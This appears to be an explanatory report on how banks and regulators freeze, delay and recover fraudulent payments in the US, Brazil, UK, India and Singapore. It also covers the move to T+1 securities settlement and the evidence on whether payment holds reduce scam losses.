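American victims can report a fraudulent transfer to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. If the case meets the FBI's criteria, a team there sends the details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. The FBI calls this the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. When someone tells the team that the money has moved to a second account, the team asks for a freeze there too. For transfers abroad, it works with the Treasury's financial crime unit and foreign police.

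In 2025, the team handled 3,900 cases in which criminals tried to steal $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million of this, or 58%. The rate was 61% for domestic transfers, and the remaining cases imply a rate of about 52% for international ones.

The FBI calls these figures success or recovery rates, but they measure money that banks froze, some of which may never have gone back to the victims. The cases are also unusual. They averaged about $300,000, and there were only 3,900 of them, compared with more than 80,000 complaints about fraudulent call centers alone. The rate is probably much lower for victims whose cases the FBI didn't take up, but the FBI doesn't publish it.

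A freeze can also help victims who haven't reported a fraud. In March 2025, a criminal posing as the title company handling a property sale sent fake payment instructions to the buyer, an older person in Missouri. The victim lost more than $1.3 million. When the receiving bank froze the account, it also found transfers from other victims.

### Recovery rates in four countries

In 2025, Singapore's Anti-Scam Command recovered more than S$140.5 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. Victims lost about S$913.1 million that year, so the recovered money equaled roughly 15% of losses. The recovery rate for 2025 scams could differ, because some of the money may have come from earlier cases.

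The rate was lower in Brazil, where banks recovered an average of 9.3% of the money that Pix users disputed in 2025, according to the Banco Central do Brasil's October 2025 presentation *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução*.

| Country | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Money frozen, as a share of attempted theft in the cases the FBI handled | 58% |
| United Kingdom | Money returned by receiving banks, as a share of authorised push payment (APP) claims | 16% |
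| Singapore | Money recovered by the police, as a share of all reported scam losses | About 15% |
| Brazil | Money recovered, as a share of disputed Pix payments | 9.3% |

The FBI's and Singapore's rates aren't directly comparable, because Singapore's is based on all reported losses, including cash and cryptocurrency, while the FBI's covers only the cases it pursued. The last three rates are probably a better guide to an ordinary scam victim's chance of getting money back from a mule.

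### Brazil's return mechanism for Pix

Brazil has had a special return mechanism, known by its Portuguese initials MED, since 2021. At first, banks could freeze money only in the first account it reached, and the central bank blames the low recovery rate on how quickly criminals split the money and move it on. Banks have had to use a new version since February 2, 2026, and the central bank scheduled its tracing of money beyond the first account to start on May 11, according to the Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026). The central bank confirmed in August that this tracing had started on time (Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0* (2026)).

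The Banco Central do Brasil sets a time limit for each step:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The victim disputes the payment | 80 days after the payment |
| The victim's bank opens a case | 30 minutes after the complaint, in 95% of cases |
| The receiving banks freeze the money | Immediately |
| The receiving banks decide whether their customers took part in the fraud | 7 days |
| The victim's bank starts the return | 72 hours after the last decision |
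| Each receiving bank sends back its share, one after another | 6 hours per bank, in 99% of cases |

When a customer first disputes a payment, the bank must open the case before it judges the complaint or asks for evidence such as a police report. This order makes sense because a week of investigation does much less harm once the money is frozen. Since October 2025, customers have also been able to dispute a payment in their banking app without speaking to anyone. The Banco Central do Brasil hoped this would speed up reports and increase the chance of getting the money back, according to its *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2026).

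The central bank's presentation gives an example of tracing. A victim loses 1,000, and the fraudster's account is empty by the time the bank tries to freeze it. Tracing the money recovers 200 from one mule account, nothing from the next and 50 from another. The last account's bank freezes 800 but returns only the 750 still missing. The victim gets the full 1,000 back, whereas the old system would have recovered nothing.

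That is an optimistic case. If a bank decides that its customer is innocent, the system cancels the freezes on later transfers that it can no longer connect to the victim. This protects people who did honest business with that customer. But if the bank clears a mule by mistake, money held by other mules further along is also released. The bank then becomes responsible for returning the money, which gives it a reason to be careful.

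If the accounts are empty and the victim's bank followed the Pix rules, neither bank has to refund the victim from its own money. In March 2026, the central bank was still working out how to measure the new system's effectiveness, and it doesn't appear to have published a recovery rate since deeper tracing began.

The mechanism covers scams, stolen credentials and payments made under threat, but not transfers sent to the wrong person by mistake or ordinary disputes about a purchase. Unlike a card chargeback, it requires the seller to be the fraudster. If a thief uses stolen money to buy a phone from an honest shop, the shop should keep the money, though it might have to wait up to a week while its bank investigates.

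Fraudsters have also used the mechanism against shops. For example, a fraudster could pay a shop, persuade it to send the money back by claiming to have paid too much, and then dispute the original payment, so the shop would lose the money twice. In September 2026, the central bank gave victims of fraudulent returns 80 days to dispute them instead of 30, according to the Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix que pode ajudar a inibir* (2026).

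### Freezing money before anyone complains

In Brazil, a bank that receives a suspicious Pix payment can use a precautionary block to freeze it for up to 72 hours, without waiting for a victim to notice fraud. The bank returns the money if it finds fraud and releases it to the recipient if it doesn't. This could help victims who still believe the fraudster, since the bank doesn't need their cooperation.

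Honest recipients may have to wait three days for their money. They can return the whole payment during the block so that an urgent payer can use another method. Each bank chooses its own criteria for suspicion. The central bank suggests checking customers' fraud records regularly, perhaps once a month, and automatically blocking payments to those with many fraud reports. This check would miss a new mule account with no record.

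British banks' power to delay payments for four days doesn't cover incoming payments. Banks must normally make these available to the recipient immediately, and can delay them only on a narrower ground.

According to the FCA, a British bank can delay an incoming payment without liability if releasing it would break the laws on money laundering or terrorist financing, or if, for reasons outside its control, the bank can't yet tell whether it would. For example, if £8,000 arrives in the account of a student who usually receives a few hundred pounds, the bank's money-laundering officer might need to ask the payer's bank about the transfer before deciding whether to release the money.

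The FCA's guidance sets no fixed time limit for delays on this ground, so a delay could in principle last longer than four days. The FCA expects the bank to decide as quickly as practicable and to release the money as soon as it can. The recipient should then get any interest as if there had been no delay. If the bank suspects that the money is criminal, it can ask the National Crime Agency for a defense against money-laundering charges before dealing with the money.

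### India's draft rules on debit holds

In September 2026, the Reserve Bank of India proposed rules for debit holds, which stop money from leaving an account, after the Supreme Court ordered it to set a standard procedure. A bank would have to hold any transaction of ₹1,000 (about $11) or more that its systems flagged as suspected mule activity. Possible signs include a payment out of proportion to the customer's declared profile or a link to a previously reported account.

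The bank would have to tell the customer immediately about the hold, the reasons for it and how to get it removed. The customer would have 20 days to explain the transaction, and the bank would then have 10 days to decide. If the customer didn't reply, the bank would have 30 days from the start of the hold to decide.

If the bank wasn't satisfied with the explanation, it would report the case to the police and continue the hold. It would have to lift the hold on the 31st day after the report unless the police or another authority told it not to. Without such an instruction, no hold could last more than 60 days in total, according to Business Standard.

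The main benefit of holding only a disputed payment, instead of freezing the whole account, would be that the account holder could still use the rest of their money. Suppose a shopkeeper has ₹200,000 in the bank, including a suspicious payment of ₹5,000. Freezing the whole account over that payment, which is 2.5% of the balance, could force the shop to close. If the bank held only the payment, the shopkeeper could still use the other ₹195,000 to buy stock and pay wages.

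However, the draft would still let a bank freeze all the money in a suspected mule account, though only as a last resort and in exceptional circumstances. The police could also extend a hold beyond 60 days. Customers would at least have a named officer to contact, and banks would have to resolve complaints within 30 days.

The low threshold could cause many false positives. A shopkeeper who explained a payment on day 1 could still wait until day 11 for a decision, whereas Brazilian banks have seven days in total to judge a suspected payment.

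According to the Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 60-Day Debit Freeze On Suspected Fraud Accounts*, the comment period closed on October 2, and the Reserve Bank plans to apply the rules from April 1, 2027, though banks could adopt them earlier. Neither newspaper mentions what would happen to accounts that banks had already frozen by then.

### Cryptocurrency and stablecoins

A victim who sends bitcoin to a fraudster's own wallet has no receiving bank to contact, and the bitcoin network has no operator who can freeze the coins or send them back. If the fraudster moves the coins to an exchange (a company that holds and trades cryptocurrency for customers), the exchange can freeze the account that received them.

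Stablecoins are tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. The companies that issue the largest ones can block tokens even in a private wallet, which gives a victim one more chance to recover the money. But a fraudster can quickly swap the stablecoins for bitcoin, which has no issuer to block it. Blocking the tokens also doesn't by itself return them to the victim.

Cryptocurrency transfers are often easier to trace than bank transfers, because most blockchains are public and investigators don't have to ask each bank for its records. In a one-month operation in March and April 2026, Singapore's police and several exchanges used blockchain analysis to find scam victims. Officers contacted victims more than 90 times and prevented over S$2.86 million in potential losses, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Joint Operation By Police And Cryptocurrency Exchanges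 Detects Over 90 Scam Victims*. The operation stopped people from sending more money, which is easier than recovering what they had already sent.

Singapore's police recovered virtual assets worth more than S$22.8 million in 2025, about 13% of the S$182.2 million that scam victims lost in cryptocurrency that year. The recovery rate for scams overall was similar, at 15%, although price changes and recoveries from earlier cases could affect the comparison.

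Other criminals pose as law firms or government officials who can recover victims' cryptocurrency, and some have impersonated staff of the FBI's complaint center. The center received more than 10,500 complaints about these recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Those losses were about twice the amount that banks froze through the FBI's process that year.

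## Shorter securities settlement and the time left to correct errors

A bank can recall a transfer only after the money has gone. In a securities trade, the buyer and seller agree on a price first and exchange the shares and money later, so they can correct some errors before the exchange. Since May 28, 2024, most American securities trades have settled one business day after the trade date (T+1) instead of two (T+2).

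Firms needed the interval between a securities trade and its settlement to agree on the details and find the shares and the money. Nobody designed it as a fraud check. Regulators shortened it because a buyer or seller can go bankrupt before the trade settles. The change produced unusually good figures on what a delay costs and how firms cope with less time to correct mistakes.

### From trade to settlement

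Suppose a fund manager in Paris buys 10,000 shares in an American company at $50 each for two pension funds. A broker makes the purchase on a New York exchange, and several steps follow:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Allocation | The manager tells the broker to put 6,000 shares in one fund's account and 4,000 in the other's |
| Confirmation | The broker sends back the price, quantity and charges for each fund |
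| Affirmation | The manager, or the custodian bank that holds the funds' assets, agrees that the details are correct |
| Netting | The clearing house offsets each broker's purchases against its sales |
| Funding | The manager obtains $500,000 for the two funds |
| Delivery | The custodian pays the broker and receives the shares at the same time |

The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC) runs the clearing house for most American share trades. The clearing house stands between the two sides of each trade, buying from the seller and selling to the buyer. If a broker buys 10,000 shares in a company for some clients and sells 9,900 for others, it only has to receive 100 from the clearing house. The broker usually delivers shares to an investment fund separately, and affirmation is the check on that delivery.

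The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, wants firms to finish the first three steps on the day of the trade, as soon as technologically practicable, according to McEntee (2023) in *DTCC Institutional Trade Processing (ITP) Update to SIFMA*. Brokers can comply through written agreements with their clients or through policies reasonably designed to meet the deadline, according to FX News Group's *SEC adopts rule changes to shorten standard settlement cycle for securities transactions*, so one late affirmation doesn't necessarily break the rule.

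### What an open trade can cost

If the seller's side goes bankrupt before delivery and the share price has risen to $52, the two funds have to pay $520,000 for shares they had agreed to buy for $500,000. They lose $20,000 rather than the whole $500,000 because the custodian pays only when the shares arrive. A longer wait gives the price more time to move and leaves more trades open when a firm fails.

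The clearing house takes on this risk for the trades it nets, and brokers pay into a clearing fund to cover it. The required payments can rise suddenly. In January 2021, Robinhood and several other brokers restricted purchases of GameStop shares after the clearing house demanded much more collateral. DTCC published a paper on faster settlement the next month.

After the move to T+1, the clearing fund fell to $9.8 billion, down 23% from its average of $12.8 billion over the previous three months and down 20% from the previous month, according to the *T+1 After Action Report* (2024) by SIFMA, ICI and DTCC. SIFMA represents securities firms, and ICI represents investment funds.

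Halving the settlement time reduced the fund by less than half, partly because one day's trades can offset another's. As a rough model, suppose that each day's open trades carry a risk of R, independent of the previous day's. Two days' trades together carry a risk of √(R² + R²), or about 1.41R, so removing one day reduces the risk by about 29%, not far from the actual fall. But the fund also rises and falls with trading volume and share prices, so the shorter cycle may not explain all of the change.

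Brokers can use the $3 billion elsewhere. If providing it costs them 5% a year, they save about $150 million annually. They also gain some protection against a default, but that protection is harder to value because large brokers rarely fail.

### A New York trade from Paris and Tokyo

For a manager overseas, the most important deadline under T+1 is the affirmation cut-off at 9 p.m. New York time on the day of the trade. Under T+2, the cut-off was 11:30 a.m. the next day, according to A-Team Insight's *New DTCC report recommends best practices to achieve T+1 settlement success*. The exchange closes at 4 p.m., so the time to affirm a trade made at the close fell from 19½ hours to five. The industry recommends finishing allocations by 7 p.m. to leave two hours for the remaining steps.

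In winter, a trade at 3:30 p.m. on a Monday has these deadlines:

| Event | New York | Paris | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker buys the shares | Monday, 3:30 p.m. | Monday, 9:30 p.m. | Tuesday, 5:30 a.m. |
| Deadline for protected currency settlement | Monday, 6 p.m. | Midnight on Monday night | Tuesday, 8 a.m. |
| Recommended deadline for allocations | Monday, 7 p.m. | Tuesday, 1 a.m. | Tuesday, 9 a.m. |
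| Affirmation deadline under T+1 | Monday, 9 p.m. | Tuesday, 3 a.m. | Tuesday, 11 a.m. |
| Affirmation deadline under T+2 | Tuesday, 11:30 a.m. | Tuesday, 5:30 p.m. | Wednesday, 1:30 a.m. |

Suppose the Paris manager's software sends the allocation at 10 p.m. but uses an old account number for the second fund. At 11 p.m., the custodian refuses to affirm the purchase of 4,000 shares. Under T+2, an employee who arrived at 9 a.m. on Tuesday would have more than eight hours to call the custodian and correct the number. Under T+1, the deadline passes six hours before that employee arrives.

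The manager can avoid this by having staff work in the evening, using an American office or paying the custodian to handle such problems. A manager in Tokyo is slightly better off, since staff who start at 9 a.m. have two hours before the deadline. In summer they have only one, because New York moves its clocks forward and Tokyo doesn't.

A trade that misses the affirmation deadline can still settle, because the broker and custodian can arrange the delivery by hand on Tuesday in New York. But Tuesday is now the settlement date, so they no longer have a spare day if the second attempt also goes wrong.

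The second fund also needs $200,000 by Tuesday. The manager could buy the dollars through CLS, a system that settles both sides of a currency trade together so that neither party pays without being paid. CLS's 6 p.m. New York deadline leaves Paris two and a half hours after this trade, and it falls while the night shift is still working on the account number. In Tokyo, the deadline passes before most offices open. Salvador (2026), in *EU move to next-day securities settlement puts pressure on post-trade operations*, recommends rehearsing this combination of a late trade, a currency purchase and a corrected allocation.

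A manager who misses the CLS deadline can buy dollars directly from a bank, but may then hand over euros before receiving the dollars. Keeping dollars ready avoids the rush to buy them but leaves less of the fund invested. Before the change, firms worried that many currency trades would have to settle outside CLS. SIFMA, ICI and DTCC report that early CLS figures showed volumes in line with past trends, which suggests that most large users adapted.

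The SEC left more time where it thought errors would be harder to fix. New share offerings priced after 4:30 p.m. settle at T+2 by default, because one day might be too short to prevent a failed settlement if something unexpected happened, according to Mondaq (2023). The parties to any trade can agree on a later date, but Davis Polk's *SEC adopts T+1 settlement effective May 2024* notes that they must expressly agree to it when they make the trade. This option helps with complicated debt offerings but is little use to someone buying on an exchange, who doesn't know the seller.

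### Affirmations and failures since the change

In a failed trade, one side doesn't deliver the shares or the money on the settlement date. If firms had needed the second day to correct their errors, failures should have risen when they lost it. The figures below come from DTCC's announcements before the change, the first-day results in DTCC (2024), the joint industry report and DTCC's *Central Matching Service Provider ("CMSP") Annual Report* for 2025, which DTCC has to file with the SEC:

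| Measure | Under T+2 | First day of T+1 settlement | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades affirmed by 9 p.m. on the trade date | 69% in December 2023, 73% in January 2024 | 94.55% | 95.60% in December 2025 |
| Failures among trades netted by the clearing house | 2.01% in May 2024 | 1.90% | 2.12% in July 2024 |
| Failures among other trades | 3.24% in May 2024 | 2.92% | 3.31% in July 2024 |

Failures barely changed. The July rates were about 0.1 percentage points above the May rates, much less than the usual daily variation. Reuters' *Wall Street Trade Failure Rate Rise in Third Day of Faster Settlement* (2024) reports that failures among netted trades rose to 2.71% on May 30, the day after the good first result. DTCC's report for 2025 says failures were still in line with those under T+2.

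On April 7, 2025, DTCC's affirmation service also processed more than 5.8 million transactions, over twice the 2024 daily average, without disruption.

Firms had taken longer to affirm trades under T+2 partly because the deadline allowed it. According to DTCC's report for 2024, they affirmed about 90% of trades by the old cut-off the next morning. By December 2024 they affirmed 97% on the trade date, a larger share in far less time. The 97% rate is higher than the other figures after the change, perhaps because it also counts trades affirmed between 9 p.m. and midnight.

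The improvement was uneven. Prime brokers, which serve hedge funds and handle about 60% of the volume, affirmed 98.65% of their trades on time in 2025. For trades affirmed directly by managers and custodians, the rate ranged from 88% to 93%. DTCC attributes the gap to this group having more firms outside the United States that don't affirm automatically. Some of these firms presumably decided that occasional manual corrections are cheaper than new software. DTCC offered small managers a discounted automation package before the change, but few took it.

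Stored settlement instructions can prevent the wrong-account error. DTCC keeps a database of more than 17 million sets of account details, which its matching service can add to a trade so that nobody has to type them. DTCC argues that this also reduces fraud, because firms no longer have to exchange and verify payment details by phone for each trade. Stored details could prevent a criminal from changing the account number on one instruction, as in the earlier invoice fraud. However, someone who changed the stored record could misdirect every trade that used it, so the owner still needs time to notice and reject a change.

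PostTrade 360's *Automation and data quality of mission-critical concern post-T+1, says new study* cites a Bloomberg analysis that put the American cost of preparing for T+1 at $30 billion, including systems, reorganisation and training. At $150 million a year, savings on the clearing fund alone would take 200 years to cover that. This comparison leaves out the protection against defaults and any lasting savings from automation, and the $30 billion may include upgrades that firms would have made anyway. Still, if the estimate is anywhere near right, the smaller clearing fund can't justify the change on its own.

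### Errors found too late

Until settlement, the broker and the manager can usually replace an incorrect record of their trade if both agree. They can change the account number or the split between the two funds without affecting whoever sold the shares on the exchange.

If the firms don't correct the error in time, the delivery may fail, but the buyer still owes the money and the seller still owes the shares. They normally try again the next day. Andrew Douglas, who chairs the British taskforce organising the move to T+1, writes in *The cost of failed settlement in a T+1 world* (2026) that a failure brings penalties, extra work and damage to a firm's reputation. If the shares have already gone to the wrong account, the firms need a new transfer to move them to the right one, and whoever received them may have to consent.

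A mistake in the order itself is harder to undo. Suppose the manager meant to buy 1,000 shares but typed 10,000. The exchange carried out the order correctly at the market price, and the seller did nothing wrong. Under either T+2 or T+1, the buyer has no right to cancel because of their own mistake, so the manager has to sell the extra 9,000 shares. If the price has fallen by $1 a share, that costs $9,000 plus fees.

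Exchanges have separate rules for cancelling trades that are clearly erroneous. On American exchanges, a firm generally has to request a review within 30 minutes of the trade, and the exchange looks mainly at how far the price was from the market. It might cancel a sale at $5 when the shares were trading at $50, but it wouldn't cancel a purchase of 10,000 shares at $50, even if the buyer had clearly meant to order 1,000. Exchanges also use price bands to prevent many trades at extreme prices.

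The deadline is short because other people rely on the price. Someone who bought shares at noon may have sold them by 12:10, and cancelling the first trade would mean they had sold shares they don't own. Shortening settlement from two days to one didn't affect this deadline, which had always passed long before settlement.

The settlement period helps little with mistaken orders, as Knight Capital, an American broker, found in August 2012 when faulty software sent millions of them in about 45 minutes. Trades then took three days to settle, but the exchanges cancelled trades in only a few stocks whose prices had moved sharply. Knight had to sell most of what it had bought and lost more than $460 million.

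The settlement delay can incidentally hinder a thief. Someone who breaks into a brokerage account and sells the owner's shares usually can't withdraw the proceeds until the sale settles, and the owner may notice the sale first. T+1 cuts that wait by a day. The owner can't normally cancel the sale to an innocent buyer, so the broker has to stop the withdrawal. Brokers can still use the much longer holds for older and impaired clients, because those holds depend on suspected exploitation, not the settlement date.

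### Preparing for October 2027 in Europe

The European Union and the United Kingdom plan to move to T+1 on October 11, 2027, and Switzerland plans to move the same month. The EU's rules are complete. ESMA's *Shortening the settlement cycle to T+1 in the EU* lists the last major pieces, the detailed standards and the guidelines on allocations and confirmations, which came out in mid-October 2026. (ESMA is the EU's securities regulator.)

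The first new requirements apply from December 7, 2026, ten months before the settlement change. Firms will have to exchange allocations and confirmations faster and use international electronic standards by default, according to ESMA's *Statement on T+1 preparations* (2026). The deadline is 11 p.m. Central European Time on the trade date, A-Team Insight reports. Verena Ross (2026), who chairs ESMA, called these requirements central to readiness for T+1.

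During those ten months, European firms will find errors earlier but still have until T+2 to correct them. If a firm discovers a wrong account number on the night of a Monday trade, it will have all of Tuesday to correct it. From October 2027, the same trade will settle on Tuesday. Regulators could have stopped after the first step if their only aim were to prevent errors, but the second is meant to reduce the risk of default.

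Settlement systems will also have to offer functions that limit the damage from late problems, as ESMA explained when it proposed the rules. With "hold and release", a firm can send its instruction early but stop it from settling until everything is ready. With partial settlement, a seller who has only 6,000 of the 10,000 shares due can deliver those on time and owe the rest.

In Britain, HM Treasury's *The Central Securities Depositories (Amendment) (Intended Settlement Date) Regulations 2026* (2026), a draft law, would take effect on the same October date if both Houses of Parliament approve it. In *About T+1 settlement*, the FCA tells firms to be ready to test their systems by the end of 2026 and warns that it may act against those that miss the 2027 deadline.

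Many firms have started preparing for one-day settlement, but few have finished. In a survey described by the UK Accelerated Settlement Taskforce (2026), 83% of British firms were working on the change, up from 66% in the third quarter of 2025, and 17% had effectively not started. Only 14% considered themselves compliant, according to Investment Week's *Fewer than one-in-seven firms ready for one-day settlements* (2026). The taskforce adds that American firms were less engaged at a comparable stage, and their transition went smoothly.

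That comparison may be too reassuring, because a European manager may have to deal with several currencies and national settlement systems, whereas American trades settle mostly in dollars through one depository. According to Jakubowski's *DTCC warns of European settlement risks ahead of T+1 transition* (2026), 68% of firms still relied on some manual trade matching in October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Plans Oct. 11, 2027, T+1 Start as Securities Lenders Address Gaps* (2026) reports that a Bank of England committee was still discussing tax requirements and how lenders would get their shares back in time. An investor who has lent out shares and then sells them now has one less day to recover them.

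Differences between settlement periods can also create costs. British trade bodies recommend T+2 for purchases of fund units, and the FCA supports this. If someone buys units on Monday and the fund invests the money the same day, the fund has to pay for its shares on Tuesday but won't receive the investor's money until Wednesday, so it has to cover the payment for a day.

The British taskforce's target after the change is for the market to match its average settlement rate for July to September 2027. This is a sensible test of whether the shorter timetable causes more failures, although firms might fail less often in those months because they are already preparing for it.

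### Same-day and instant settlement

Same-day settlement (T+0) would remove the overnight risk that remains under T+1 and could release more of the clearing fund. DTCC can already settle trades on the same day, according to A-Team Insight, and some firms may want to do so voluntarily. Instant settlement would exchange the shares and money at the moment of the trade, so neither party would risk the other's default.

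The industry opposes making either one compulsory. SIFMA, ICI and DTCC argue that T+0 would require firms to rebuild many of their processes, and they want an independent study of the costs and benefits first. Most respondents to an ESMA consultation also thought the costs would far exceed the benefits. These firms have a financial reason to object, since they would have to pay for the change, but the objections about funding are hard to dismiss.

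Instant settlement would largely end netting. Currently, a broker that buys 10,000 shares and sells 9,900 on the same day has to pay for only the remaining 100, or $5,000 at $50 a share. If each trade settled immediately and the purchases came first, the broker would need $500,000 in the morning, though it would get most of it back by the afternoon. Settling trades at the end of the same day could preserve netting, but an investment manager in Paris who bought at 9:30 p.m. would have to find dollars that night.

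Many overseas investors would therefore have to buy dollars before trading securities. Those currency purchases would have less protection if they couldn't be settled on CLS's timetable, and investors who then decided not to buy securities would be left holding unused dollars.

They would also have to check account details before trading, because the shares would arrive, or the trade would fail, before anyone could correct a wrong number. Stored instructions make this fairly easy for an established client. For a new client, the manager might have to delay the order, and the share price could rise during the wait.

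## Measuring whether delays reduce fraud

Securities firms could judge the move to T+1 settlement because they already counted failed trades every day. Banks publish far less about the payments they hold. Britain and Singapore have reported lower scam losses since their banks gained new ways to delay payments, but the published figures don't show how much of the fall, if any, the delays caused.

### Four outcomes of a delay

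Suppose a bank holds 600 payments in a month, of which 100 are fraudulent. Forty of the victims cancel, so the bank reports 40 frauds prevented. But 12 of them later pay the same fraudster through another bank, and another eight would have backed out after an ordinary warning, so the hold prevented only 20 frauds. In the earlier formula, q, the share of held frauds that the hold prevents, is 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the break-even chance of fraud doubles from about 0.85% to 1.7%.

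The bank also delayed 500 legitimate payments, and some of those customers may have taken their business elsewhere. Each outcome needs its own measurement:

| Outcome | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud stopped | Customers' losses over the following months, with and without a hold | Counting every cancelled payment as a fraud prevented |
| Fraud moved elsewhere | Losses through other banks, cards, cash and cryptocurrency | Looking only at the payments the hold covers |
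| Legitimate payments delayed | The number, the length of each delay and any late fees | Relying on complaints, which many people never make |
| Customers lost | Closed accounts and payments that customers move to other firms | Using national totals, which don't change when someone switches banks |

National payment totals are the main British evidence on whether payment holds drive customers away. Faster Payments carried 12% more payments in the year after October 2024, according to Frontier Economics, so people didn't abandon the system. But some could still have switched from a bank that held their payments to one that didn't.

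### Britain's refund rule

Since October 7, 2024, payment firms in Britain have had to refund victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost equally. The requirement covers domestic transfers by individuals, very small businesses and charities, but not payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Firms normally have five business days to pay, or up to 35 if they need more information.

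Many large banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code from 2019. But the sending bank generally bore the cost, so the receiving bank had less financial reason to look for mule accounts.

For its July 2026 evaluation of the rule, Frontier Economics collected data from 23 payment firms. It compared April to December 2023 with the year from October 2024, and treated the months between as a transition because firms were already preparing for the rule. To compare the periods fairly, it counted losses only if victims reported them within six months of paying. For the number of payments, it included only those reported within three months.

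| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses to comparable scams | About £350 million a year | About £275 million a year | Down 21%, or £73 million a year |
| Losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 | Down 36% |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 | Down 12% |

The annual totals in the first row are approximate figures calculated from the size of the fall. Losses per £1 million fell faster than total losses partly because people sent more money through the system.

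The evaluation had no control group, because the rule applied to the whole market at once. Frontier's main evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the firms with the most fraud improved the most. The five firms with the highest rates of scam money received, relative to their payments, cut those rates by 52% to 94%. At the five with the lowest rates, the change was no more than 23%, and some didn't improve.

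This pattern fits the incentives, but some of it could be chance. A firm that criminals happened to target heavily in 2023 would probably have had a better year in 2025 under any rules. On the other hand, the £73 million estimate assumes that fraud would have stayed level without the rule. Frontier thinks it might have grown, in which case the rule prevented more fraud than estimated.

The fall in the number of scam payments also didn't last. By June 2025, victims were making 44,600 scam payments a month, more than at the 2023 peak. Most of the increase came from scams involving smaller sums, such as fake online sales. Some firms reported that fraudsters had responded to tighter controls on large payments by asking for several smaller ones.

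### Why scam claims rose while losses fell

On the day the evaluation came out, UK Finance (2026) pointed out that its own figures showed APP fraud rising by 19% in 2025. Frontier Economics dates a fraud by when the victim paid, while UK Finance dates it by when the bank closed the claim, so a loss from 2024 can appear in UK Finance's figures for 2025. When Frontier sorted its own data by claim date, it also found that fraud had risen, by 20% from the second half of 2023 to the second half of 2025.

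The payment date is the better choice for judging a delay, since a hold can't affect payments made before it existed. But Frontier's six-month limit leaves out many investment and romance scams, which victims often discover much later. If those scams fell as much as the others, the total reduction would be £91 million a year. Frontier considers that assumption reasonable because banks have the most to gain from preventing large losses. However, fraudsters deceive the victims of these scams for longest, so banks may find them harder to protect.

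### Fraud that moved abroad

The refund rule may have pushed some fraud into payments it doesn't cover. Consumers' losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and claims rose from 3,200 to 11,900. Stricter checks on British mule accounts could have led fraudsters to use foreign ones instead. Frontier couldn't establish whether this happened or whether international scams would have grown anyway.

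The answer affects whether the rule was worth its cost. Frontier Economics estimates that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and reporting data. Subtracting this from the £73 million reduction leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. A wider Frontier calculation adds £18 million for scams not yet reported and subtracts the £39 million increase in international losses, giving a result between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain, before counting any harm to honest customers from delayed payments.

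In *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, the Payment Systems Regulator gives only the more favorable range and attributes the whole fall in scams to its policy. If the policy also caused the whole increase in international losses, more than half of the £73 million reduction was fraud that moved abroad.

Trends in other types of fraud were mixed. Claims for scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same two years, but they were already growing before the regulator completed the rule, and some firms include these claims in their main figures. Total unauthorised fraud hardly changed, but within it card fraud rose by £44 million and remote banking fraud fell by £48 million.

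### The missing data on Britain's payment delays

The evaluation doesn't measure the effect of the 2024 power to delay suspicious payments, which Frontier Economics lists as outside its scope. The power took effect 23 days after the refund rule, so both were in force for nearly all of the "after" period. Some of the £73 million reduction could therefore come from longer holds, but a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effect from that of the refund rule.

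Individual firms' accounts don't show whether delays reduce fraud either. Eight firms told Frontier that they had introduced holds or pauses for high-risk payments since 2023. One had forecast losses of £15 million to £20 million a year under the refund rule, and its actual losses were about half that. But the firm had also introduced new detection models, warnings and checks on incoming payments, and its forecast could have been too high.

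The government forecast a net benefit of £87.7 million from the delay power, almost all from refunds that banks would no longer have to pay. The Regulatory Policy Committee rated the plan for monitoring the results as weak and asked for details of the data the government would collect. According to industry slides, *PIF LRWG 14 March*, the FCA intended to discuss reporting requirements with payment firms to check that they used the power proportionately.

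In June 2026, an MP asked how often banks had used the power in 2025 and how much fraud they had interrupted. HM Treasury's reply, *Payments* (2026), states that the Treasury doesn't collect this data. The Treasury gave the same answer to a separate question about the power's effectiveness. The minister named the FCA as the responsible regulator but didn't say whether the FCA had the figures.

Banks must already record their grounds for each delay, so they should be able to report the number of delays and their outcomes fairly easily. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the refund rules for December 2026, which would be a convenient time to ask for this information.

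### Singapore's falling scam losses

Singapore's large banks introduced their 24-hour hold on rapid outflows on October 15, 2025, so it covered only the last 11 weeks of the year. Scam losses for the whole year fell by about 18% to S$913.1 million, and the number of scam and cybercrime cases fell by 24.8%, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026).

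The Singapore Police Force also reports a fall in the first half of 2026:

| | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam cases | 26,563 | 19,644 | 16,821 |
| Amount lost | S$522.4 million | S$500.2 million | S$410.6 million |

These figures offer some support for the hold. Losses fell by 4.3% in the year before the hold began and by 17.9% in the year it began. The number of cases with losses of at least S$100,000, which are more likely to involve accounts that the hold covers, fell by 24.5%.

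But the number of cases was already falling faster before the hold began. The big drop in losses also seems to have come before the hold had been in force for a full six months. Subtracting losses in the first half of 2025 from the annual total leaves about S$413 million for the second half, almost the same as in the first half of 2026. This calculation is rough, because the police may have revised their figures since publishing the annual total.

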